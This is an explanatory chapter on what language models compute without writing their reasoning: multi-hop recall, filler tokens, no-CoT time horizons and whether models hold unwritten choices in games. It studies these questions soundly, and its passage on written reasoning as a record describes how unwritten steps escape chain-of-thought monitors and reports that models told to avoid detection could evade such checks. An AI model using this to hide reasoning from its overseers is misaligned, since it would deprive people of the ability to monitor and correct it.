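What J-space implies about experience depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Global workspace theory holds that a mental state is conscious because its information is widely available, though in the brain this happens through loops that a transformer lacks within a single pass. Recurrent processing theory requires such loops, so it appears to rule out consciousness in an ordinary transformer. Other theories require a biological brain, so under them it doesn't matter how a model organises its information.

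Even if access were enough for experience, it would be unclear who or what was having the experience. The base model has a working J-space but no consistent point of view, and the assistant's perspective appears in the J-space only after further training. People rarely have access to their thoughts without a sense of self, except perhaps in states such as those produced by deep meditation or psychedelic drugs.

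## How much can a model work out without writing its steps?

When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 could answer without writing the intermediate step, "spider". To find out how many such steps a model can take, researchers stop it from writing any and see which questions it still gets right.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) used a typical version of the test in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They turned off the model's reasoning mode and showed it ten questions, each followed directly by its answer. They then asked a new question and began the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the next token had to start the answer. Some companies don't let outsiders write the beginning of a reply, so researchers can only instruct those models to answer immediately. If a model doesn't always do so, the replies that comply may not be a fair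 sample.

The model can still compute at every position of the question, but because its depth is limited, it must complete any chain of dependent steps in one pass up through the layers.

### Why the order of the layers matters

Bob Dylan was born in Minnesota, whose capital is Saint Paul. To complete the prompt "The capital of the US state where Bob Dylan was born is", the model has to identify the state early enough to then find its capital.

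Suppose "Minnesota" first appears in the residual stream at layer 25. If the weights that connect Minnesota with Saint Paul are in layer 35, they can act on it. If they are in layer 15, "Minnesota" appears too late for them to act on it, at this position or any later one.

The same model could easily answer "What is the capital of Minnesota?" because the state's name is in the input, where every layer can use it. A model can therefore store both facts but fail to combine them.

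Researchers call the middle item, here Minnesota, the bridge entity. In 2024, Biran and colleagues found that models often identify it in the early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. They then took vectors from late layers and put them back into earlier layers of the same model, so that those layers could use them. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), this corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises such studies as showing that the model often retrieves the bridge entity correctly but doesn't use it in its higher layers.

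The lookups may not always happen in such a neat sequence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that recall also runs across tokens, as the accumulated context makes related facts more likely to be recalled. In the Dylan example, "capital", "state" and the singer's name might together make Saint Paul somewhat more likely before the model has clearly identified Minnesota. It is uncertain how much this recall determines the final answer, though its influence seems to grow in weaker models and on questions with more steps.

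### Ruling out lucky guesses

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. It may have learned to associate "Bob Dylan" directly with "Saint Paul" because they appeared in the same training documents, or it may have guessed a common answer. For example, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, includes a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which a model could guess because Johansson is an American actress. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

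Inventing the facts gives researchers more control, because no document from pretraining could contain the answers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real.

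So the models could combine facts without writing the steps, but learning two facts was not enough for them to do it. The difference may arise because pretraining repeats real facts in many contexts, which might make them available at more than one depth in the network. Facts learned briefly in fine-tuning might be available only in a few layers, which may not be the layers where the model needs them to combine the facts.

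### From two steps to ten

In 2023, Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for cases where a model can answer each step of a two-step question separately but fails on the whole question. Models have since improved, but their success depends heavily on where the facts come from.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested this in DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. The questions followed chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and the models had learned every fact in the chains. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37–64% of two-step questions correctly and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps.

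The models did much better when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains of the same kind. All three then got at least 94% right with up to three steps. At six steps, Kimi got 29% right and the other two fell to chance. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could also use memory, accuracy at six steps was 36–71%. Looking up a fact in the prompt is apparently easier for the network than recalling it, perhaps because attention can fetch it at many layers.

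OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further on at least some tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong ("no-CoT" means without chain of thought), reports that Astra made up to ten consecutive lookups without error on a test called N-hop lookup. The earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Another post from that month, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …*, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a selection of multi-step questions. Sol did badly on all of them, while Astra's performance ranged from good to bad.

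Astra may reuse its layers in a loop, so its scores may not show what a conventional transformer can do. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) also reports the possible loop.

### More positions, but no more depth

When a model can't write its reasoning, researchers can still let it do more computation before it answers by adding filler tokens after the question. These may be dots, the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals. The sequence is the same for every question, so it gives no information about the answer.

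At each filler token, such as a dot, the network runs all its layers and can attend to the question. If a model is asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, it could retrieve 74 at one dot and 6 at another, then add them just before answering.

Filler tokens, such as dots, let a model do more steps in parallel but hardly any more in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found the same for longer prompts. Filler adds so few sequential steps because it is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom the way a token the model chooses can.

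Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its size grows only polynomially with the input. Adding n² or n³ filler tokens to an input of length n makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so the model is still limited to TC⁰. A long enough chain of thought can take it beyond that limit.

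Filler can still make a large difference to problems within the class. Pfau and colleagues showed this with a task called 3SUM. The model receives a list of number tuples and has to say whether any three add up to zero in every place, ignoring multiples of ten. For example, the list might be

(0, 5), (7, 5), (2, 2), (1, 3).

The answer is yes, because the last three add up to (10, 10). A list of 12 tuples contains 220 triples, which is a lot to check at once, but only 66 pairs. With filler, the model can add a different pair at each dot. The next layer checks whether any third tuple completes the sum, and the final position checks whether any dot found a match.

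Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on this task. Models that used filler reached 100% accuracy, while models that had to answer immediately did poorly on the longer lists, even with five times as many training steps.

### Early models got nothing from dots

The models in the 3SUM experiment learned to use the dots only with special training. Pfau and colleagues mixed examples containing dots with examples that had all the pairwise sums written out. Those sums don't depend on one another, so by training on the written steps, the network learned a method it could run in parallel.

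Pfau and colleagues also trained models on written solutions in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning. These models did not learn to use the filler dots effectively. Ordinary text therefore seems a poor way to teach the skill, and Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

Tests of commercial models from 2023 had been consistent with that expectation. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots and found that the model did no better than when it answered immediately. Pfau and colleagues cite the same result for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question sets.

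Also in 2023, Goyal and colleagues tried to teach models to use extra positions by adding a special "pause" token. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, models that saw pause tokens throughout pretraining improved on a range of tests, while adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

Repeating the question didn't help either. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), it neither improved nor reduced the models' performance on three collections of factual and reading questions.

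### Newer models improve without special training

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported different results in December 2025. He gave recent models mathematics problems and had them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when he added filler. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. As far as outsiders know, nobody had trained the model to use filler or repetition.

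Greenblatt found a larger relative gain in later work on recalled facts. Brauer and colleagues report that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on two kinds of problem, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. One kind was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The other was arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. These are some of their results:

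| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
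| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is less reliable because it is one of the models for which outsiders cannot write the start of a reply. GPT-5.5 scored above 98% on both tasks without filler, so it had little room to improve.

Filler therefore helps several models, but far from all of them. The benefit also depends on which filler is used. Counting did not improve Qwen3-235B's multiplication, though some other sequences did. The sequences that worked best for this model with ten examples in the prompt were among the worst with none.

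### What the extra tokens might be doing

The obvious explanation is that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. They can help even without adding depth. If a calculation fits within the model's layers but often goes wrong, several attempts in parallel might give a more reliable result.

Repeating a problem may also help because the model can process the second copy after seeing the whole problem. If a passage comes before a question, for example, the model first processes the passage without knowing the question, but it can process the second copy of the passage with the question in mind. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) give this explanation for their results in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Across 70 combinations of model and test, repeating the prompt helped in 47 and hurt in none. With reasoning turned on, the effect was neutral or slightly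 positive. They also observe that reasoning models often learn to restate parts of the request, which may give them the same benefit.

A list of numbers doesn't repeat the passage, so the explanation for why repetition helps can't explain why filler helps. Some of filler's effect may not come from extra work on the question either. Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler to all the earlier text, so the network could not work on the problem at those positions. Qwen3-235B still did better with filler than without it on multiplication problems given without examples. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or that the answer's later position in the text mattered.

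Filler can also change the kind of reply a model gives. When the filler was a list of animals or colours, the multiplication score of another model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from 90.6% to almost zero because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. Some apparent gains from filler might therefore come from keeping a model in the required format.

It is also unclear how models learned to use filler. Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use it through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answers. Training on the answers could still change what the network computed at the filler tokens, through the same route that makes pre-caching possible. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler but gained no lasting advantage from using them.

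Pretraining itself might teach the skill. When the next token is easy to predict, the network has capacity left over to prepare for later ones, and the next number in a count is among the easiest tokens to predict. Pfau and colleagues make a similar point, that any string could serve as filler if it requires little computation of its own.

### Finding the work inside the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for the calculation itself in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither had gone through reinforcement learning for chain of thought. The tasks had intermediate results that the researchers could look for:

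| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Recall two facts and add them | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and pick out a letter | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Find one variable from others in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

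The arrows show accuracy without filler, then with it. Putting the filler before the question gave no benefit. This fits the idea that the models use the filler to work on the question, since filler can't attend to a question that comes later. Scrambled numbers and letters helped less than sequences in their normal order.

At one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, the answer position directed about 16% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler dots, it directed 3 or 4% to the question and 13 to 18% to the dots. The dots' positions attended to the question, so information seemed to pass from the question through the dots to the answer.

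The researchers then used the logit lens to read the vectors at those positions. When DeepSeek had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number was easiest to read in the early dots and the second in later ones. In correct attempts, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In failed attempts, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

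To test whether the answer depended on this content, they ran DeepSeek on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They then replaced the stored keys and values at the dots in the second question's run with those from the first. This raised the first question's answer from a typical rank of 96 among the model's possible next tokens to rank 11, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

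They could also transplant the two facts in an addition separately. In one comparison, replacing the 12 filler positions where the lens had found the first number had 93% of the effect of replacing all 53. Replacing the other 41 had little effect. This is strong evidence that the model was computing at particular filler positions and using the results, though most transplants did not change the answer completely.

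The equations also test the claim that filler adds no depth. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, one after another up the layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore looked more like one ordinary pass with extra width than like a hidden version of the written solution.

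A model can also write its own filler. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason, to write filler instead of words, and it did so in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots, and to 45.8% with 25 numbers. The model did this computation while writing tokens, but much of what it computed at each dot had no bearing on the next dot.

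### How long would the problem take a person?

Counting steps doesn't work well for mathematics, where people can divide the same solution into three steps or ten. Greenblatt instead estimated how long each problem would take a person. He then looked for the length at which a model answering at once would succeed half the time, which he called its time horizon. The usual way to find it is to fit a curve such as

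p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln t + b)),

where t is the time a person needs and p is the model's chance of success. The slope a is negative because longer problems are harder. The horizon is the time at which p = ½, which is e^(−b/a).

Greenblatt put the horizon for Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes, and estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every nine months. The main weakness is that he used a language model's estimates of how long people would take to solve the problems, rather than timing people. If every estimate were half the true time, the horizon would be seven minutes, but the doubling time would be unchanged. If the estimates were further off for hard problems than for easy ones, the doubling time could be wrong too.

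*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (September 2026) ran into a different problem, because Astra's scores did not consistently fall as problems took people longer. The study used a collection of tests called Think Fast, on which GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, including some with problems that take people a long time, but it did badly on some short puzzles, solving only 15% of the problems in KenKen, a number puzzle, and 31% of the sudokus.

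These uneven results produce an almost flat curve. The fitted horizon was two and a half hours at 50% but one minute at 80%. With such a shallow slope, small changes in the data can change the horizon a lot.

To make the estimate more stable, the researchers added ten imaginary tests with problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail every one. This lowered the fitted horizon to 18.7 minutes. They concluded the true horizon was probably around 15 to 40 minutes.

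A commenter objected that the data didn't support a score of zero, since Astra seemed able to solve about half of the 2-to-4-hour problems. The estimate also depends on how many tests the researchers imagine. The median was 21 minutes with ten imagined tests, 39 minutes with three, and more than an hour with one. When the researchers instead removed the tests on which Astra scored almost perfectly, they got 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out what the model does best.

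The results on competition mathematics don't rely on imaginary tests. Astra answered 77% of the problems correctly without written reasoning, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Its median estimated horizon on them was 24 minutes, with a 95% interval of 17 to 41. If horizons had doubled every nine months from Opus 4.5's 3.5 minutes, they would have reached only about seven minutes by then. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different problems and human times, but it suggests that Astra is above the earlier trend.

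Filler also helped Astra on competition mathematics, where five hundred counting tokens raised its score by 12 points, to nearly 90%. But on one test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

Astra has a horizon of 24 minutes, but the sudoku and KenKen results alone show that it can't do everything a person could do with 24 minutes of silent thought. Different tasks are difficult for people and for models, and a model may recognise in one pass a pattern that a person has to work out.

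### Written reasoning as a record

A model doesn't have to write down a step that it can complete within its layers, so its chain of thought may omit a short calculation or a two-step recall that decided the answer. As models improve, they can leave out longer steps. They can also do useful computation while writing filler, so a meaningless passage may still affect the answer.

The missing steps may still be recoverable. Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that applies the logit lens across the filler, collects the words and numbers that stand out, and has another language model interpret them. The procedure identified the intermediate results in 82 to 94% of correct attempts, without access to the question or the answer. But the tasks were simple, a word or number could express each intermediate result, and the models were not concealing them. The procedure also requires the model's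 internal vectors, which companies with closed models do not release.

Developers have begun to report the problem in their own systems. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI states that, under adversarial conditions, models of Astra's class could evade the systems it uses to check their chains of thought. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

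## Can a model keep a choice it has not written down?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play rock, paper, scissors by secretly picking one and replying once it has decided. The chatbot says it has chosen and, when asked what it chose, answers "rock". It may have settled on rock before saying it had chosen, or only when it had to name something. In the tests of silent arithmetic and recall, the question determined the right answer, but here any of the three will do, so the model has to pick one itself and keep that choice until asked.

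Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, use rock, paper, scissors to work out what would make a model's claim to have chosen true. If it has chosen, nearly all the probability for its next answer should already be on one option, not spread across all three. Researchers can check this by repeatedly restarting the model from the same point and comparing its answers, which they couldn't do with a person.

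### The argument from the transcript

Jahrens and Martinetz argue that an ordinary language model cannot make such a choice internally. The first part of their argument concerns the architecture. The model's internal state after t tokens is a fixed function of those tokens:

State_t = f(X_1, …, X_t).

Chance enters only when the software picks a token, and that token then becomes part of the text. Someone who has the whole transcript and knows the probabilities it leads to therefore learns nothing more about the next output Y_t by looking inside the model. In terms of mutual information,

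I(State_t; Y_t | X_1, …, X_t) = H(Y_t | X_1, …, X_t) − H(Y_t | State_t, X_1, …, X_t) = 0,

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the transcript leaves rock, paper and scissors equally likely, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits, and it is still 1.58 bits after an inspection of every vector in the network. With a person who had privately picked paper, a look inside their head would reduce it to zero.

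The second part concerns training. Many people have written the equivalent of "OK, I've picked one", and the text up to that point doesn't reveal what they picked. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's prediction towards the average over all of them:

P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) = E_speaker[P(speaker writes x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})].

Suppose speakers choose rock, paper and scissors equally often. A model that gives each option a third of the probability has an average next-token loss of 1.10. A model that commits to rock, giving it 98% and the others 1% each, has an average loss of 3.08, so training on such text penalises committing to one option.

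Jahrens and Martinetz think this also wastes computation. A model asked to solve x² − 4x + 3 = 0 might factor it or use the quadratic formula. Until it has written down its choice, it has to prepare for both methods or risk preparing for the wrong one. This is consistent with the rhyme experiments, in which features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude before it wrote the line.

### Choices that the transcript determines

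The equation is correct, but it doesn't rule out a stored choice. A model could always choose rock after this opening, store "rock" in its key-value cache, and answer accordingly however the user asks. Every replay would give the same answer, as it should if the model had chosen. The mutual information would still be zero, because the transcript determines the choice.

A model could also derive its choice from the exact wording of the request, so that a small change in phrasing would lead it to choose paper instead. The user would then have no practical way to predict the choice without running the model. Once in the cache, the choice would stay available for the rest of the conversation.

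Models do hold choices they have not written down, such as the rhyme Claude planned at a line break. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured when an answer becomes settled. They asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before answering. At each token, they compared the probabilities the model would give the two possible answers if the answer came next. The preference for the eventual answer reached at least 88%, and stayed with that answer, an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. This preference settled on the eventual answer even when that answer was wrong. Changing the model's vectors shifted the preference but did not reliably change what the model wrote, so the measurement shows when the preference became stable but not what caused the answer.

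Jahrens and Martinetz anticipate the point about fixed choices and argue that, even if such choices counted as thoughts, training would still keep the probabilities spread out. This is a claim about what models learn rather than what the architecture permits. It applies best to pretraining, because reinforcement learning rewards outcomes and does not train the model to match the range of things people write.

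Their definition of a thought is also narrow. To exclude reflexes, habits and character traits, it requires hidden information that influences the output and is not a deterministic function of the observable input. This also excludes mental arithmetic. The product of 17 and 23 follows from the question, so by this definition a person who works it out silently is not thinking, and neither is a model that silently identifies a spider before giving its number of legs. The definition fits a free choice among equally good options much better than it fits thought in general.

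Another objection is that the software's random numbers could be fixed in advance, which would make the answer "rock" certain before the user asked for it. Jahrens and Martinetz respond that a real choice should stay the same when the question is reworded, whereas asking "what is your choice?" instead of "what did you choose?" might produce a different answer. In their example, ChatGPT claimed to have thought of an actor. When the user gave up, it named Keanu Reeves. When the user instead asked, from the same point in the conversation, whether the actor was Keanu Reeves, it answered no.

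An earlier paper, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), gives a similar account of Twenty Questions, in which the model never commits to an object. Each answer shrinks the set of objects that fit all the answers so far, and the model produces the "revealed" object only at the end. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares this to a version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the players secretly agree not to choose a word and each answer only has to be consistent with the ones before.

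### Ten questions that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden choices in 17 models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They define latent state persistence as the ability to set up a value internally, keep it over several turns and work with it, without writing it down. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

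In their first experiment, the conversation begins with a request to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, followed by a reply that claims to have done so. The researchers then ask whether the number is 1. In a separate copy of the conversation they ask whether it is 2, and so on up to 10. If the number x was fixed before the question, and the model answers honestly, then

Σ_i P(yes | "is it i?") = Σ_x P(x) Σ_i 1(i = x) = 1,

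where 1(i = x) is 1 if i is the chosen number and 0 otherwise. Someone who has picked 4 would answer "yes" in one of the ten copies and "no" in the other nine. If different runs start with different numbers, the ten shares of "yes" answers still add up to one.

Huang and colleagues asked each question 200 times:

| Model | Sum of the ten "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1.085 |
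| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

Seven of the 17 models never answered "yes" to any number. They claimed to have a number from 1 to 10 and then denied all ten. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models treat each question as a guess that is probably wrong, as nine in ten would be. (The sum they report for o1-mini is slightly below zero, which is impossible, so the figures contain at least one error.)

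A sum far from one shows that the answers did not come from a number fixed in advance, but a sum of one does not prove that the model chose a number. A model that answered "yes" at random 10% of the time would also have a sum of one. So would a model that imitated people exactly. If 30% of people pick 7, it would say "yes" to 7 in 30% of runs, and the shares for the ten numbers would add up to 100%. Imitating people exactly therefore does not explain why some models have a sum of zero. Later training may have taught them to give the single most likely answer, which is "no" for every number.

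The apparent success of the August version of GPT-4o depends on the range. When the researchers changed the range to 1 to 3, the sum was 2.18, and for 1 to 20 it was 0.08. When they used 1 to 10 and made the sampling nearly deterministic, the model said "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of runs and almost never to anything but 6 or 7. On that one question, it behaved much like a model with a fixed choice determined by the transcript. People also favour 7 when asked for a number, so the model may simply have learned their preference.

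### Sixty objects and a mind-reading trick

The second experiment resembles Twenty Questions but allows up to 250 questions. The model first generates a statement that it has picked an object, and the questions then compare that object with others in volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The researchers had ranked 60 objects, from a coffee bean to the Great Pyramid of Giza. A game ends in failure when no object on the list fits all the answers, for example when the answers make the object both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

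GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the task getting harder as the game goes on. Someone with an object in mind only has to compare it with the one in the question, whereas a model that hasn't chosen an object has to find an answer consistent with all its earlier ones.

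However, a control experiment suggests that much of the difficulty comes from something other than keeping a hidden choice. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o at every step which object it had, it still contradicted itself in 79% of games. When they also gave it the correct rankings, it did so in 72.5%. They emphasise the improvement over the original game, where the figure was 86.5%, but most of the failures remain even when the model doesn't have to remember a hidden object. The game is therefore better evidence about errors in comparing objects than about hidden choices.

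The third experiment comes from stage magic. The performer asks someone to think of four numbers in order and change them step by step. With 2, 7, 4 and 9, the routine might go like this:

1. Repeat the sequence: 2, 7, 4, 9, 2, 7, 4, 9.
2. Move the first two numbers to the end: 4, 9, 2, 7, 4, 9, 2, 7.
3. Put the first three numbers somewhere in the middle: 7, 4, 4, 9, 2, 9, 2, 7.
4. Set the first number, 7, aside.

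The number at the end of the sequence is always the same as the one set aside. The remaining steps remove every other number, so the number left must match the one set aside, whatever the starting numbers.

The model had to name both numbers at the end. Without written reasoning, most models named a matching pair in fewer than 6% of 150 attempts. Llama 3.1 405B did best, with 26%. Reasoning models generally did much better. DeepSeek-R1 matched the numbers every time and o3-mini matched them in 96.7% of attempts, but o4-mini matched them in only 36%.

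The reasoning models may have succeeded without keeping four numbers in mind. The earlier replies, such as "Okay! I've got 4 numbers", followed a fixed template. A reasoning model could have invented four numbers when the final question arrived, written out all the steps and found a matching pair. Huang and colleagues agree that the written reasoning replaces the missing internal state. The fixed replies also limit what the number game can show about reasoning models, because they include no earlier reasoning in which the model could have picked a number.

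### Hangman

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied a game that depends on a secret. The host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in the blanks where a guessed letter occurs.

They offer a proof that a model which sees only the public conversation cannot both leave the word open in that conversation and answer consistently with a fixed word. Suppose the word has six letters, and both "planet" and "puzzle" fit everything so far. The player asks about the letter A. The rules require different replies,

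R(planet, H, "A") ≠ R(puzzle, H, "A"),

where H is the conversation so far. If the word is "planet", the host must put an A in third place. If it is "puzzle", the host must say there is no A. But the model's reply comes from the probabilities π(reply | H, "A"), which are the same in both cases because the conversation is the same. No single set of probabilities can give the right reply for both words. Adding randomness doesn't help, since one reply has to be certain with "planet" and a different one with "puzzle".

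The proof shows that such a model cannot play correctly for every possible secret, but it could still play correctly for one. A model that always used "planet" after the same opening would answer every guess consistently, and to anyone who didn't know it always used that word, other words would still be possible given the conversation. Like the argument from mutual information, the theorem excludes a fresh choice that the transcript does not determine, but not a fixed choice computed from the opening message.

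In the experiments, a program played four turns of Hangman with the model, and the researchers then split the game into several branches. In one branch, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, all of which fitted the game so far, and one was the revealed word. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four.

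Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of model and method:

| What the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Also all its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Also private notes, rewritten after each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Without a private record, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B tended to deny every word, including the one it revealed in another branch, much like the models that denied every number from 1 to 10. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words at once.

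The models also tended to reveal the same few words. GPT-OSS 120B usually revealed "planet", GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python", and the larger Qwen model leaned towards "apple". The models still failed most of the time, even though a strong favourite should make it easier to stay consistent without any memory. Apparently, a model can have a favourite word to reveal and still not answer other questions as if that were the word.

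Four existing memory systems for language models did no better than the public conversation alone, scoring at most 14% in Hangman. They save and search what the user and the model have said, which does not include the secret. The private notes work because, after each reply, a separate step with access to the model's reasoning for that turn writes down the word. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the reasoning.

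The same problem could affect serious uses such as medical training. In another test, the model played a patient with a hidden illness while a medical student asked about symptoms. When the models had only the public conversation to rely on, they were consistent in 2 to 26% of sessions, so a student could practise on a patient whose illness was never fixed. Private notes raised the rate to between 56% and 96% for three of the models. Qwen3 32B was consistent in only 18% of sessions with notes, and it tended to reveal the illness.

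### Lost memory or no choice at all?

The table's second row shows that reasoning models can choose a word, but they fail to keep it in ordinary chats because the software usually deletes their reasoning between turns. Baldelli and colleagues observed this in November 2025 with Gemini 3, which shows users a summary of its reasoning. In the summary for its first turn, the secret word was "GALAXY", and the model showed six blanks. When the user asked whether there was an A, the word in the next summary was "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A.

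One reply is therefore that these experiments show a lack of memory rather than a lack of thought. A person who lost all memory of the previous minute, and then read in a transcript that they had picked a word, would also have to guess the word or make one up. We would not conclude from this that they had been unable to think.

This is a good reply for Gemini, whose word existed until the software removed it, but not for a model that answers without written reasoning, because nothing was deleted in that case. The software keeps the cache from the earlier turns or recomputes the same vectors from the same text. If the network had settled on a number while processing "I've thought of one", later positions could still use it. The inconsistent answers suggest that these models never settled on a number, or not in a form that could guide their answers.

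Even the successful models wrote their secrets down in hidden reasoning or private notes that the user couldn't see, so they didn't need to keep a choice they hadn't written down.

### A word given and a word claimed

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compared a choice that a model merely claims to have made with one it has been given. He showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". All runs of the same model had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. If the shared state had contained one choice that controlled the answer, the answers would have agreed.

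In another version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the models gave about 99.9% of the probability to the right answer. When the sampling process picked an option and the result was written into the text, the models kept that option in about 99% of later branches.

These results bear on *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), in which one model secretly picks a target from ten numbers or objects and another tries to guess it. The researchers asked the first model for its target at various points and interpreted its changing answers as drift in its internal belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when no choice had been set, and essentially none when the prompt contained one. The first model may therefore have produced a new answer each time it was asked, without having made an original choice.

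A model can easily keep a secret that is written in its context, because attention can look up the token at any layer. Training also rewards this lookup, because later text usually agrees with a secret stated earlier. Models told to keep a word such as "aquariums" in mind while copying a sentence have the same advantage, since the word is in the prompt.

No token records a claimed choice of a number or word. The network would have to pick one of several equally good options using only the text so far, and pretraining penalises that kind of commitment. The choice would also have to form in an early enough layer for later layers to compute whether the number was even or whether the word contained an A.

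Jahrens and Martinetz propose starting each conversation with a random vector or number that the user does not see. Developers would train the model so that all continuations with the same random input reflect the same unspoken choice, and different inputs lead to different choices. The model's state would still be a fixed function of its full input, but that input could now differ between conversations with identical transcripts. They also suggest passing information from the upper layers back to the lower ones, so that the model could build on a choice after making it. They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would learn to keep a free choice in its vectors alone.

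## What changes when a model reasons in vectors instead of words?

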